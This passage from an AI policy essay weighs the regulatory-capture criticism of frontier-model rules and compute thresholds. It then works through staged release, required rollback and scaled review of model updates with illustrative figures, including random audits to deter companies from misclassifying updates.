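*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Sacks argues that the rules impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb, especially if they sell only one family of models. Companies that make many small custom models can't spread the cost in the same way.

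This is a serious argument. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. Established companies could then face less competition, even if nobody intended that. Some people who favour regulation share this worry. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) criticises President Trump for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the solution.

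The best reply is that a law for frontier companies need not apply to small ones, though whether it does depends on where legislators set the threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations because leading models use about 100 times more. But an Anthropic co-founder has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of Sacks's figure for leading models, so a threshold close to his figure could exempt some of the most capable models. A threshold based on a company's spending or a model's measured abilities would answer Sacks's objection better than a higher compute threshold.

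Exempting small companies has its own risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Legislators could give small developers free tests or longer deadlines instead of a full exemption, though this would cost public money.

Some of Amodei's other positions don't fit the accusation well. A company that wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to exempt from liability companies that follow the federal rules. Amodei opposes that exemption and wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Still, Anthropic could benefit from rules that discourage new competitors, whatever Amodei intends. Congress should therefore get its cost estimates and thresholds from people who don't work for the affected companies.

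### Staged release, rollback and scaled review

Regulators can also choose a *staged release*, which falls between a long review and an immediate release to everyone. The company gives an update to a few users first and expands it if the results are good. Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a day, an update raises its error rate from 5% to 7%, and it takes a week to find out whether each answer was correct. If everyone gets the update at once, it causes about 14,000 extra errors before the company has the 820 checked cases it needs to detect the change. If only 1% of cases go to the new version, the number falls to about 160.

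Staged release works much less well for a small product. A hospital that checks 20 cases a week can't learn much from 1% of them. The company also has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI didn't do in its small user trial of GPT-4o. Staged release also offers little protection against harms that need only one malicious user, unless the company chooses the first users carefully.

*Required rollback* would make a provider keep the previous version and be able to restore it within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. In the model, this reduces d. A regulator could allow a shorter review for companies that have shown in a drill that they can switch back quickly. If the product depends on another company's model, that model's host would also have to keep the old snapshot available.

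Rollback has limits. The old version may contain the security flaw that the update was meant to repair, and an agent may have stored faulty notes that the old version will read. A developer that has published a model's weights can't roll back copies on other people's computers. For such a release, d could be very large, so the case for checking first is much stronger than for a model that stays on the developer's own servers.

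*Scaled review* matches the length of the review to the update. With c = 0.7, b = 1 and h = 100 as before, the model gives these results for three invented updates:

| Update | p | d | K | Longest worthwhile review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tone for a chatbot | 0.01 | 7 days | 0 | 5 days |
| A new underlying model for the same chatbot | 0.05 | 10 days | 0 | 37 days |
| A frontier model with much greater abilities | 0.02 | 30 days | 4,000 | 100 days |

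These are upper limits, and a reviewer who can find the same faults in three days shouldn't take five. The regulator should judge the size of an update by how much the system's behaviour, abilities or purpose has changed, not by the amount of training.

A company that classifies its own updates will be tempted to call a large change small. A regulator could discourage this by fully reviewing a random sample of supposedly small updates. If it chose one in twenty, a company that misclassified ten updates would have about a 40% chance of having at least one of them reviewed. The penalty for misclassification would have to outweigh what the company gained from the other nine.
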